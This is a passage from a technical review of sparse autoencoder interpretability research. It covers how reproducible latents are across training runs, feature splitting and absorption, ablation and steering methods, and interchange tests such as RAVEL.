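The ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible, but they needed about three times as many active latents as the TopK SAEs to explain 86% of the variance. One plausible reason for their reproducibility is the penalty on how strongly their latents activate. This penalty also prevented most of the irreproducible latents that Delisle and Tan traced to massive activations.

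Separate training runs can learn almost entirely different latents when many more are allowed to be active at once. Lim and colleagues trained three SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. After a billion tokens, 64% of the latents reappeared in both other runs when 64 could be active at a time, 56% when 128 could, and 3% when 256 could. At 256, most latents had almost stopped firing, but even among the rest only about 16% reappeared. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations well when they can use 256 directions for each 512-dimensional vector.

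### More training data

Ghosh and colleagues studied how much data an SAE needs by comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with one trained on 500 million. They tested four architectures on three language models. The results below are for a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents, about 80 of them active at a time, trained on Gemma-2-2B.

| Training activations | Loss recovered | Automated interpretation | Probing accuracy, one latent | RAVEL |
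|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.732 | 0.555 |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 0.833 | 0.787 | 0.540 |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 0.835 | 0.729 | 0.578 |
| 500 million | 0.987 | 0.821 | 0.765 | 0.573 |

Loss recovered was already close to its final value after training on 5 million activations, and the other scores fluctuated without a clear trend, but reproducibility kept improving. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma, the share of latents matching the reference trained on 500 million activations rose from 2% at 5 million activations to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%.

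The contrast is real, but the loss-recovered scale exaggerates it somewhat. The SAE trained on 5 million activations left 2.1% of the loss unrecovered, compared with 1.3% for the reference, so by this measure the smaller run did about 60% more damage to the model's predictions.

The study doesn't compare training error with held-out error, so it gives no direct evidence of statistical overfitting. Any gap between the two would probably be small on average, since each SAE used its selected activations only once.

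It is also unclear whether the amount of data caused the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps the same and used each activation once, but these can't both be true with their batch size of 2,048. At that size, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller runs had fewer steps, their latents may have had less time to settle.

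The SAEs may also have started from the same random weights. In two of the three matched pairs the paper prints as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely with independent starts. If the starting weights were the same, SAEs with different seeds would probably match less well than these figures suggest. The study gives no figure for two separate runs on 500 million activations, so we don't know how close 29% is to the best possible agreement.

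Training on activations that were far apart from one another, instead of a random sample, gave higher automated interpretation scores in 79% of comparisons but worse reconstruction. Part of the difference may come from sparsity. In the 5-million run from the table, the SAE trained on spread-out activations averaged 51 active latents, compared with 80 for the one trained on a random sample.

### Stability with a stronger encoder

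*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether a more expressive encoder makes separate runs agree. Starting from a TopK SAE, it makes three changes in turn. It allows negative entries in the code, adds the penalty on interference between directions, and replaces the one-pass encoder with a five-step one:

$$z^{(i)} = \mathrm{AbsTopK}_k\big(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x-b)\big), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0 .$$

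AbsTopK keeps the $k$ entries with the largest absolute values. The latents active at one step raise or lower the scores at the next through the learned matrix $S$. A one-pass encoder can't make this correction.

The table compares separate runs on synthetic data and on Pythia-160M. Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs on an input, divided by the number active in either.

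| SAE | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Error, Pythia | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative codes | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With interference penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

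On the synthetic data, the five-step encoder made the dictionaries and codes almost identical across runs. A more expressive encoder can therefore make an SAE more stable, at least when the data are noiseless sums of a few true directions. The large gain from negative codes is less surprising, because the generated features could have negative strengths. An ordinary TopK SAE would need two latents for each of the 4,096 features, and it had only 4,096 latents.

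On Pythia, the five-step encoder reduced the error by 17% compared with the version before it, but its dictionaries and codes were less stable than those of both that version and the ordinary TopK SAE. The same happened on DINOv2, an image model. Negative codes alone gave the most stable dictionaries on both models.

The paper suggests that the remaining obstacle is optimisation, meaning that training stops at different solutions even though the encoder could represent a common one. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the extra fit came from noise, or from structure that several dictionaries can describe equally well.

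### Comparing widths by stitching

Latents in SAEs of different widths can't all match one to one, because the wider SAE has more of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) instead used stitching, which involves moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measuring the effect on performance. Novel latents improve the smaller SAE when added to it, and reconstruction latents replace latents in the smaller SAE that behave similarly.

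Suppose a small SAE has a "dog" latent with the direction (1, 0), and the activation for a labrador is (1, 0.5). With the "dog" latent at strength 1, the squared error is 0.25. A larger SAE has a "labrador" latent that reconstructs the whole activation. If we add it to the small SAE, the "dog" latent still fires, so the output is (2, 0.5) and the error rises to 1. Replacing the "dog" latent with it reduces the error to zero, but we would have to bring over latents for the other breeds too, or the small SAE would no longer reconstruct those breeds' activations.

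Leask and colleagues found both kinds of latent in larger SAEs. They concluded that small SAEs are incomplete, since larger ones contain information that the small ones miss. They also trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a large SAE, and found that many of the large SAE's latents could be broken down into combinations of latents from a smaller SAE. The latents in a larger dictionary therefore aren't necessarily more basic.

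Stitching shows which latents a wider dictionary adds to a narrower one, but not whether those latents represent features of the network. A latent that fits a common disturbance would also count as novel, because adding it would reduce the reconstruction error.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about width. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, then under certain conditions larger dictionaries recover more and more of the most common ones. They tested this on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in every larger SAE.

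This is consistent with the finding that wider SAEs agree less across seeds. Seventy percent of 4,096 latents is about 2,900, or about 2% of a dictionary with 131,072. A wide SAE could contain all of these and still have many latents that depend on the seed.

### Splitting and absorption

Dorrell's dogs and labradors were hypothetical, but researchers have used a spelling task to observe both feature splitting and feature absorption in trained SAEs. In splitting, one SAE may have a latent for words that start with L, while another has separate latents for capital L and lowercase l. *A is for Absorption* (2024) notes that this isn't necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and either description may be useful.

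Researchers detect splitting by training a probe to recognise a word's first letter from one latent, then from two. They count a split if the second latent raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same test and counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4.

In absorption, a latent for words starting with L may stay off for "lion" because a separate "lion" latent also encodes the first letter. The standard test uses a linear probe to find the direction for the first letter in the network's activations, then counts the cases where the SAE's main latents for that letter fail to detect it. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents.

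Splitting and absorption differ from fitting noise because the latents involved respond to real properties of the text, such as a capital L or the word "lion", and will do so just as reliably in new documents. A latent that has fitted noise in a few training examples has no such property to respond to. Splitting raises the question of how finely to divide a property, while absorption makes a description such as "starts with L" wrong in particular, predictable cases.

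Statistical overfitting should shrink with more training data, but in the ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on Gemma, the absorbed fraction was about 0.10 higher with 500 million activations than with 5 million. This fits Dorrell's argument that the usual loss favours absorption even with unlimited data.

However, absorption probably isn't the main reason seeds disagree. Paulo and Belrose note that absorption and seed disagreement respond differently to training settings. For example, having fewer active latents increases absorption but also increases agreement between seeds.

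Peng and colleagues predict that a general latent lost to splitting can return in a still wider SAE if the sparsity is right, and they found some cases of this. In their tests on word prefixes, geography and biological species, SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 latents best recovered both the general and the specific levels.

### What agreement between runs can establish

A latent that returns with many seeds is unlikely to be an accident of its starting weights, but it could still be an accident of the training sample. Paulo and Belrose, Lim and colleagues, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* all gave every seed the same data in the same order, so a latent that had memorised something peculiar to that data could reappear in every run. Training the second SAE on separate documents would be a better test for statistical overfitting. Peng and colleagues went further and used five different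 kinds of text. Across pairs of these text types, between 26% and 59% of latents were shared, compared with at most 15% of principal components.

Shared starting weights can also make SAEs agree. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so they suspect that an earlier successful attempt to match latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma depended on the shared seed.

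Separate runs can also agree because they share a training objective. In the ReLU SAEs on Gemma, the share of latents matching the reference rose from 28% to 47% between 5 and 50 million activations, but the absorbed fraction also rose by about 0.07, so the general latents had more exceptions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's mixed latents would probably recur across seeds too, because mixing correlated features reduces the error when L0 is too low.

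The SAE's training objective alone doesn't produce stable latents on every set of activations, though. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated its experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automated interpretation scores could remain high on the same random network, so reproducibility was the better test of whether the SAE had found something that depended on the network's training. The result comes from only one network and doesn't show that each stable latent in the trained GPT-2 is a feature.

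An unstable latent may still correspond to something real. The same paper generated activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of other runs. The learned plane varied much less across SAEs than the learned directions within it.

Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2, where the unstable latents from different runs pointed in different directions but covered much the same region of activation space. A researcher could reasonably conclude that the region is real without trusting any one latent in it. The paper doesn't establish that all unstable latents arise this way, and some may be noise.

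Unstable latents also seem to matter less to the network's predictions. Removing random groups of unstable latents from the reconstructions raised the loss much less than removing random groups of stable ones, even though the unstable groups were four times as large to compensate for their lower firing rates. But an average over random groups can hide a single latent that matters a lot in a rare context.

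## Removing and steering single latents

Researchers find out what a single latent contributes by changing its activation while the network runs and seeing how the output responds. Ablation removes the latent's contribution, and steering adds to it.

### How to edit one latent

An SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$ never quite equals the activation $x$. If a researcher sets a latent to zero, decodes the code and passes the result to the next layer, the output changes for two reasons, because the network has lost both the latent and everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The usual remedy is to put the reconstruction error back:

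1. Run the network on a text up to the SAE's layer and encode the activation $x$.
2. Decode the unmodified code and record the error, $x - \hat{x}$.
3. Set latent $j$ to zero and decode again.
4. Add the recorded error to the result and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the output with the network's original output on the same text.

Because the decoder is linear, these steps amount to

$$x' = x - f_j(x)\, d_j ,$$

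where $f_j(x)$ is the latent's strength and $d_j$ its dictionary direction. In the two-neuron example, removing latent 3 from (1.3, 1.5) leaves only the error, about (0.17, 0.00). The next layer depends on the sum of the two neurons, which falls from 2.8 to about 0.17.

A researcher can also leave the error out of both runs and compare the full reconstruction with the reconstruction minus one latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses each method in a different experiment. In both methods, the two runs differ only in the latent, but the methods can give different results because later layers may respond differently to a reconstructed activation than to a real one.

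Steering adds $s\,d_j$ to the activation, where $s$ is a chosen dose. A researcher can also set the latent to a value $c$ by adding $(c - f_j(x))\,d_j$. Setting the latent to its average value is a common alternative to setting it to zero, especially if it is nearly always on.

The simplest measure of an edit is the size of its effect, such as the change in the log probability of the correct answer. Effects of opposite sign can cancel in an average, so it helps to report the average absolute change as well. Another measure is specificity, which Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, calculates by dividing the change in the intended output by the average absolute change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the edit changed the intended output about as much as it changed the others on average.

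The effect should also match the latent's description. If a latent stands for the Turkish language, removing it should make the word "Turkish" less likely. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma-2-9B, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical measure of association had selected 39 latents for this task. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%, although that edit was a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows only that such cases occur.

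### A perfect correlation with no effect

Suppose the two neurons have activations (1, 1) on English sentences and (1.6, 1.4) on French ones. The French activation is (1.5, 1.5) plus the disturbance (0.1, −0.1) from earlier. Suppose also that an SAE has a latent along the disturbance, with direction (0.71, −0.71). This latent fires at 0.14 on every French sentence and stays off on every English one.

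The next layer's output is the sum, which is 3 for French and 2 for English. The latent therefore correlates perfectly with both the language and the output. A regression of the output on the latent's strength has a slope of about 7.1, which predicts that removing the latent will lower the output by 1. But removing it turns (1.6, 1.4) into (1.5, 1.5), which leaves the output at 3.

Guo and colleagues work out when such predictions succeed. Let $F(x)$ be the output as a function of the activation, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the edit. For small edits, the average effect is approximately

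$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big],$$

where the gradient $\nabla F$ gives the rate at which the output changes with each coordinate. In the example the gradient is (1, 1) and the edit is (−0.1, 0.1), so $\alpha$ is zero. Their theorem splits the gap between the regression's prediction and $\alpha$ into parts with different causes:

- **Curvature.** A regression fits one slope across all prompts, while the gradient measures the response near each prompt. The two agree if the output is a linear function of the activation.
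- **Companion directions.** Across natural prompts, other parts of the activation rise and fall with the latent, but the edit leaves them where they are. This accounts for the whole gap in the French example, where the sum also rises on French sentences.
- **Uneven edits.** Ablation removes more from an activation where the latent is stronger. If the output is also more sensitive there, the average edit multiplied by the average sensitivity gives the wrong answer. Steering by a fixed amount avoids this problem.

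Association predicts the first-order effect only when these parts vanish or cancel. The theorem doesn't cover the full effect of a large edit, which can differ from the first-order effect. In one of the paper's examples, an activation is 0 or 2 equally often, and the output is $x^2/4$. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. The regression predicts 0.5, while the gradient predicts 1.

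Running prompts without editing the network or computing gradients may not reveal the effect of removing a latent. In the French example, a researcher who sees only the two activations and the outputs 2 and 3 can't tell that the output is the sum. It could equally be $2 + (x_1 - 1)/0.6$, in which case removing the latent would lower it by 0.17, or $2 + (x_2 - 1)/0.4$, in which case removal would raise it by 0.25. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit is not a combination of the differences between observed activations, the same observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

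This condition held almost completely in their tests, which compared prompts in groups of at most 11. The differences within a group span at most 10 dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those dimensions. A larger and more varied set of prompts would cover more directions, but companion directions could still cause a regression to give misleading results.

The tests used four language models, each with an SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. The researchers selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others. For each latent, they compared the gradient, which requires one backward pass per prompt, with a regression on the latent's direction at the final token.

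| Model | Size of first-order effect relative to regression slope (median) | Ablations where the gradient gave the right sign | Ablations where the regression gave the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The regression predicted the correct sign less than half the time, partly because it used only the final token, while ablation removed each latent at every position except the first. If a latent never fired on the final token, the regression predicted no effect, and the researchers counted that as the wrong sign. Regressions on averages over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

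The difference also changes which latents a researcher would choose. Choosing by gradient found the latent with the largest steering effect in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 3 for the original selection statistic and 1 for the regression slope. Ranking by association is therefore a poor way to find the latents that most affect an output, at least on these tasks. It is still useful for listing candidates to test.

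### Latents that match a direction but never fire

Bal examined a different gap, between a latent's dictionary direction and its activity. The experiment used a toy network that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions and then tries to rebuild them. It kept 22 features and dropped 10. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations and paired each kept feature with the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. For each pair, Bal presented the feature alone, removed the latent and measured the specificity.

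In a good SAE with 4 latents active at a time, removing the matched latent typically changed the target feature 169 times as much as it changed the other features. In a deliberately poor SAE with 13 latents active at a time, the median specificity was exactly zero. For 17 of the 22 latent-feature pairs in the poor SAE, the matched latent never fired on any of 500 examples of the feature, so removing it had no effect.

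The abstract overstates this result. It says that up to 77% of features passing a cosine cutoff of 0.90 were inert, but the 77% is 17 of all 22 pairs, whether or not they passed. The text identifies only one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92.

Bal then retrained both SAEs with a procedure that gives identical results on every run, and repeated the audit. The good SAE recovered all 22 features at the 0.90 cutoff, and 2 of its matched latents were inert. The poor SAE recovered 18, and 3 of its matched latents were inert. Bal considers the qualitative finding confirmed and says the counts changed because training reached different weights. But SAEs with the poor setting had earlier recovered about 11% of the features on average over three runs, and this one recovered 82%. We can't infer how common inert matches are elsewhere from single runs on such a small network.

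All five inert matches in the repeated audit had the same cause. The toy network had stored some features in pairs that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8. The good SAE gave these two features one latent, which fired on every example of feature 1 and none of feature 8, because a latent's strength can't be negative. Its absolute cosine with feature 8 was nevertheless 0.9997. Matching by signed cosine would have ruled out all five pairs, so the finding is partly a warning about absolute cosines.

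The same latent could still steer feature 8. When Bal gave it a negative value, which its encoder never produces, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other features' outputs. Ablation tests the latent as the SAE activates it, while steering tests only its direction, so a latent can fail one test and do very well on the other.

Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts with 16 hand-written prompts each. There were no true directions to match against, so Bal estimated each concept's direction as the difference between average activations on prompts with and without the concept, and lowered the cosine cutoff to 0.5. Only 7 concepts passed, and one of the matched latents never fired on its concept. The median specificity was 1.6, so removing a typical latent affected words for its concept little more than words for the other concepts. The sample is small,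 with seven latents from one layer, and the use of estimated directions may partly explain the poor matches.

### The same latent in different contexts

A latent may have a real effect that differs from one text to the next. Removing it always moves the activation along the same line, but the later layers can turn that movement into different changes in the output. Hoang and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-2B with three SAEs of about 65,000 latents each. They removed a latent in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the score of every word in the vocabulary changed, and compared the directions of these changes. If the average cosine between the changes is close to 1, removing the latent shifts the output in nearly the same direction every time.

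One set of latents came from tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a random word from earlier in the text. The researchers chose latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples, making 239 selections across four tasks and three SAEs. Only 3 of these had a consistent direction of effect. Another set came from RAVEL, where an interchange intervention identified latents involved in recalling a city's country. Of the 10,632 latents in this set with enough usable contexts, 25 had a consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36% of the RAVEL latents, depending on the SAE, had effects with simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

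The latents still mattered despite these low numbers. In one task, the model had to find certain trigger words and answer with the label that the prompt attached to them. Removing nine selected latents together from the TopK SAE lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar firing rates and strengths lowered it only to 93.6% on average. Removing the selected latents did more damage than removing the matched ones in all 12 combinations of prompt-dependent task and SAE.

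A latent that helps with copying would also be expected to change word scores inconsistently. It should raise the score of "apple" when the word to copy is "apple", and the score of "car" when the word is "car". It could therefore support the correct answer every time and still fail this test. For such a latent, the change in the correct answer's score would be a better measure of consistency. The test is more relevant to a claim that a latent promotes one particular word or idea, because such a latent should change word scores in the same way across contexts.

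### What to compare an effect with

Almost any edit changes the output a little, so an effect needs a baseline. One baseline is an edit of the same length in a random direction. In the two-neuron example, steering by one unit along (1, 0) raises the sum by 1. Steering by one unit in a random direction changes the sum by 0.90 on average, so the effect of steering along (1, 0) is little evidence for that direction.

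In larger networks this baseline is too easy to beat, as it was in the tests of SAE reconstruction error. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions has an average absolute cosine of only 0.017 with the gradient. A latent with a cosine of 0.1 would have about six times the effect, and it could reach 0.1 just by pointing towards a region where the activations vary a lot.

Other latents are therefore a stronger control. They should have firing rates similar to the tested latent's, because removing a latent that is usually off changes nothing on most texts. They should also have similar strengths, or the edits will differ in size. The number of controls matters too, because a latent that is no different from its 20 controls still has a 1 in 21 chance of having the largest effect. That may be acceptable for one latent chosen in advance, but among 1,000 such latents, about 48 would have larger effects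 than all their controls.

The dose should stay within the range the latent reaches on real text. A larger dose can push the network into states that no text produces, where its behaviour is weak evidence of the latent's normal role. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the gradient predicted the effect of very small doses almost perfectly. It still gave the right sign for nearly all latents at a dose equal to the latent's highest observed activation, but at five times that dose, most effects differed from the prediction by more than half. Testing several doses also helps, because a steady trend is easier to interpret than a single large change.

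Finally, the researcher should measure the effect on prompts that were not used to choose the latent, because luck inflates the top result, as it does in the search for latents that match a label. If the new prompts use different templates, they also show whether the effect depends on the wording of the original ones.

### A worked case from neutrino physics

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) combined most of these precautions in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*. They studied PolarBERT, a network that analyses simulated data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses them to predict where the neutrino came from. The head receives no other input, so information about the event can't bypass an edit to the summary.

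The researchers divided a million events into separate sets. They used 85% to train and choose an SAE with 1,024 latents, and kept the rest for a staged test with thresholds set in advance:

1. On 7% of the events, they looked for latents that distinguish one type of event from another. A main candidate had to rank a random event of the right type above one of the other type at least 75% of the time.
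2. On another 6%, they checked the chosen latents again. They also compared events matched for properties such as total light and number of light pulses, in case a latent was really tracking one of those.
3. On the last 2%, they removed each latent and compared the effect with that of removing 20 latents with similar firing rates. For the direction head, the error had to rise by at least 0.05 degrees and by at least two standard deviations more than in the controls. The effect also had to be selective for the type of event in question.
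4. They repeated the tests on SAEs trained with three other seeds.

The best candidate latent fired on bright events with little noise. It ranked the events correctly 91% of the time on fresh data, and at least 79% of the time after matching. Yet removing it raised the direction error by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 for the controls. For scale, replacing the whole summary with its average changed the prediction by 56 degrees. Setting the latent to values from other events also made no difference, and the result was the same with all four SAEs.

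A negative result like this could mean that the edit was too weak to affect anything. To check, the researchers trained a second head on the same summaries to predict the size of the direction error. Bright, clean events should be easier to reconstruct, so the latent should be useful for this prediction. Removing the latent raised the predicted error by about 36%, far more than removing the controls did, and this too held for all four SAEs. The latent and the activations were the same in both tests, so whether the network uses a latent depends on which later computation is tested.

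The direction result has two weaknesses. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues didn't add the reconstruction error back, although the controls went through the same SAE and so shared the problem. They also report the change in average error, in which events whose predictions improve can cancel out events whose predictions get worse. The average angle between the old and new predictions would avoid this cancellation.

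Another latent had the opposite profile. Its average activation rose with total light, but it could not reliably separate bright events from dim ones and failed the matching tests. Removing it raised the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright, clean events and 10.9 degrees on dim, clean ones. Raising it above its natural value also made the predictions worse. If the head used this latent as a measure of brightness, raising it should have had a different effect from lowering it. The researchers concluded instead that it helps keep the summary in a form the head can use.

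### What an effect leaves open

Large effects can also come from how an SAE divides up an activation. When one of Delisle and Tan's tilted latents was removed, most of the damage occurred because it no longer cancelled another latent. A control using a random direction of equal length would not have revealed this, because removing the latent did much more damage than chance.

Even a specific effect that fits the description doesn't show that the network treats the latent as a separate variable. Suppose the network has one direction $u$ for the word "the" and another, $v$, for physics, and later layers use each independently. An SAE may still learn a single latent along $u + v$ for "the" in physics texts. Removing this latent removes both parts, so the network becomes less likely to follow "the" with a physics term. This effect matches the description and could easily exceed every control,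 on fresh prompts and at natural doses.

If the network instead had a single unit for "the" in physics, the same edit could produce the same change in the output. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to change $u$ and $v$ separately and see whether later layers respond to each one alone.

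## Testing for intermediate variables the model uses

In an online discussion, a critic of SAEs imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers interpret the request and reduce it to about fifty numbers, such as size, tail length and neck length, and the next thirty layers draw the picture from these numbers alone. Once the network starts drawing, it no longer has a separate quantity for "giraffe", only a set of measurements that match a giraffe's.

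A wide SAE trained on the drawing layers may still learn a latent for "giraffe" and another for "elephant", because one active latent per picture gives a very sparse code. An even wider SAE may add one for "fat giraffe". These latents would be easy to interpret and would fire reliably on new requests. Steering with them would also work, although no later step uses a "giraffe" variable.

An intermediate variable is a quantity that the network computes from its input and that later layers use to produce the output. In the thought experiment, neck length is an intermediate variable and "giraffe" is not. An example with two measurements, neck length and body width, shows how a researcher could find this out. A giraffe has a neck length of 2 and a body width of 1, and a hippo has a neck length of 0.5 and a body width of 2. The activation is (neck, width), and the SAE has one latent for each animal.

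The rival account is that the later layers find the nearest familiar animal and reproduce a memorized drawing of it. The table shows what each account predicts will happen when a researcher edits the activation for a hippo.

| Edit | New activation | Picture if the network uses neck and width separately | Picture if it first finds the nearest animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 2) | Hippo | Hippo |
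| Switch from the "hippo" latent to the "giraffe" latent | (2, 1) | Giraffe | Giraffe |
| Copy only the giraffe's neck length | (2, 2) | Wide animal with a long neck | Giraffe |
| Copy only the giraffe's width | (0.5, 1) | Narrow animal with a short neck | Hippo |

Switching the animal latents produces a giraffe on both accounts, so it can't tell them apart. Copying one measurement can.

The animal latents can't make the neck edit. Copying only the value of the "giraffe" latent gives (2.5, 3), copying only that of the "hippo" latent gives (0, 0), and copying both gives (2, 1). A "fat giraffe" latent would point towards (2, 2), but it is off for both the giraffe and the hippo, so copying its value would change nothing. Adding it would improve the reconstruction of fat giraffes but still wouldn't let the researcher change the neck alone.

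A reply in the same discussion was that language models, unlike this network, do many tasks, roughly one at a time. The animal measurements would then be inactive on most texts, and an SAE that also had to cover every other task might not have room for a thousand separate animals, so it could do better by learning the fifty measurements. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the dictionary being too small for the animals, which is less likely with a wider SAE.

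### Swapping values between inputs

In an interchange intervention, the researcher replaces part of the activation on one input with its value on another, for example by copying the giraffe's neck length into the hippo's activation. The network produces each copied value on the other input, although the combination may be new.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing a whole explanation with such swaps. The explanation takes the form of a causal model, a small set of variables with rules for how they determine the output. A test has five steps:

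1. State the causal model, for example that the picture depends on neck length and width separately.
2. Align each variable with a part of the network's activation, such as a set of latents.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and copy the part aligned with one variable from the source to the base.
4. Make the same change in the causal model and work out its output.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, and count how often the network's output matches the causal model's.

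If the variable is aligned with a set $S$ of latents, the copying step changes the base activation $x$ to

$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in S} \big(f_j(x_{\text{source}}) - f_j(x)\big)\, d_j .$$

This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error on the base input unchanged. If that error contains some information about neck length, the information remains after the swap and may weaken its effect.

The choice of pairs matters as much as their number. When both animals have the same neck length, the causal model predicts no change, so an edit that does nothing will pass. A good test uses pairs for which the variable differs and rival causal models predict different outputs. A test that only exchanged whole animals would give both accounts in the table a perfect score.

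### How RAVEL scores a swap

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to facts a language model has learned. Its dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. A city, for instance, has a country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To test a candidate for the continent variable, a researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the candidate's value with its value from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should answer "Asia". The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

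Each RAVEL score given earlier is the average of a cause score and an isolation score. The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The isolation score is the share of swaps that leave the other attributes unchanged.

Copying the entire activation should change the continent but also the language, so its average would be about 50%, no better than doing nothing. A latent for Paris as a whole would have the same problem as the "giraffe" latent, because swapping it for a Tokyo latent would change every attribute.

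SAEs did badly in the first RAVEL results, which used Llama2-7B. On held-out entities, such as cities, the SAE's latents scored 48.6%, slightly worse than doing nothing. The best method, multi-task distributed alignment search, scored 60.1%. During training, it tries many swaps and adjusts a small set of directions until the target attribute changes and the others do not. The gap was larger on held-out prompt templates (46.8% against 65.6%).

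The comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage for two reasons. Huang and colleagues chose its latents with a classifier that predicted the attribute, whereas the leading methods learned from the results of swaps. They also note that an SAE with reconstruction error is an unfaithful description of the model, a problem the other methods did not have. The low score therefore shows that latents chosen for predicting an attribute can be poor tools for changing it, but not that the SAE lacked useful latents.

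None of the five supervised methods easily separated country from language, or latitude from longitude. These pairs may be entangled in the network itself, in which case no method could get a perfect score. A supervised method's score roughly shows how much separation is possible, so it is a better reference for an SAE than 100%.

### Stronger inference and wider dictionaries

RAVEL can test whether a more expressive encoder finds structure the network can't use. If the encoder's extra computation found only such structure, swapping its latents should not give better control over the network's answers than swapping those of a simpler encoder.

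Vafaii and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with BeFOND, the competing-latents method that had done well on synthetic data. They trained dictionaries of about 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 and 524,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and varied the number of inference steps from 1 to 40. Sparse probing accuracy peaked within the first few steps, while the RAVEL score generally kept improving with more steps.

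This is probably because duplicate latents interfere with swaps but not with label prediction. To predict a label, a latent only has to be more active on texts with the label than on others, even if several latents respond to the same evidence. But if two latents both carry information about the continent and the researcher copies only one in a swap, the other still indicates the old answer. Further competition between latents can remove this duplication.

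The table compares BeFOND after ten inference steps with BatchTopK, whose encoder works in one pass. Both were trained on the same 50 million tokens. Probing accuracy is measured using a single latent.

| Latents | BeFOND, probing | BatchTopK, probing | BeFOND, RAVEL | BatchTopK, RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.786 | 0.729 |
| 65,000 | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.814 | 0.745 |
| 131,000 | 0.785 | 0.773 | 0.816 | 0.751 |
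| 524,000 | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.827 | 0.748 |

At the largest width, BeFOND scored higher on both parts of RAVEL, with 0.800 against 0.719 for cause and 0.854 against 0.776 for isolation. Its advantage on probing was much smaller, so a researcher who used only probing would have missed most of the difference.

These results are good evidence that an SAE can use stronger inference without losing its connection to the network's computation. They don't show that inference alone produces the gain, because BeFOND also has a different learning rule. Another iterative method in the same experiments, which learned its dictionary with a standard optimiser, scored 0.685 on RAVEL at the largest width, lower than BatchTopK. BeFOND also took roughly 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

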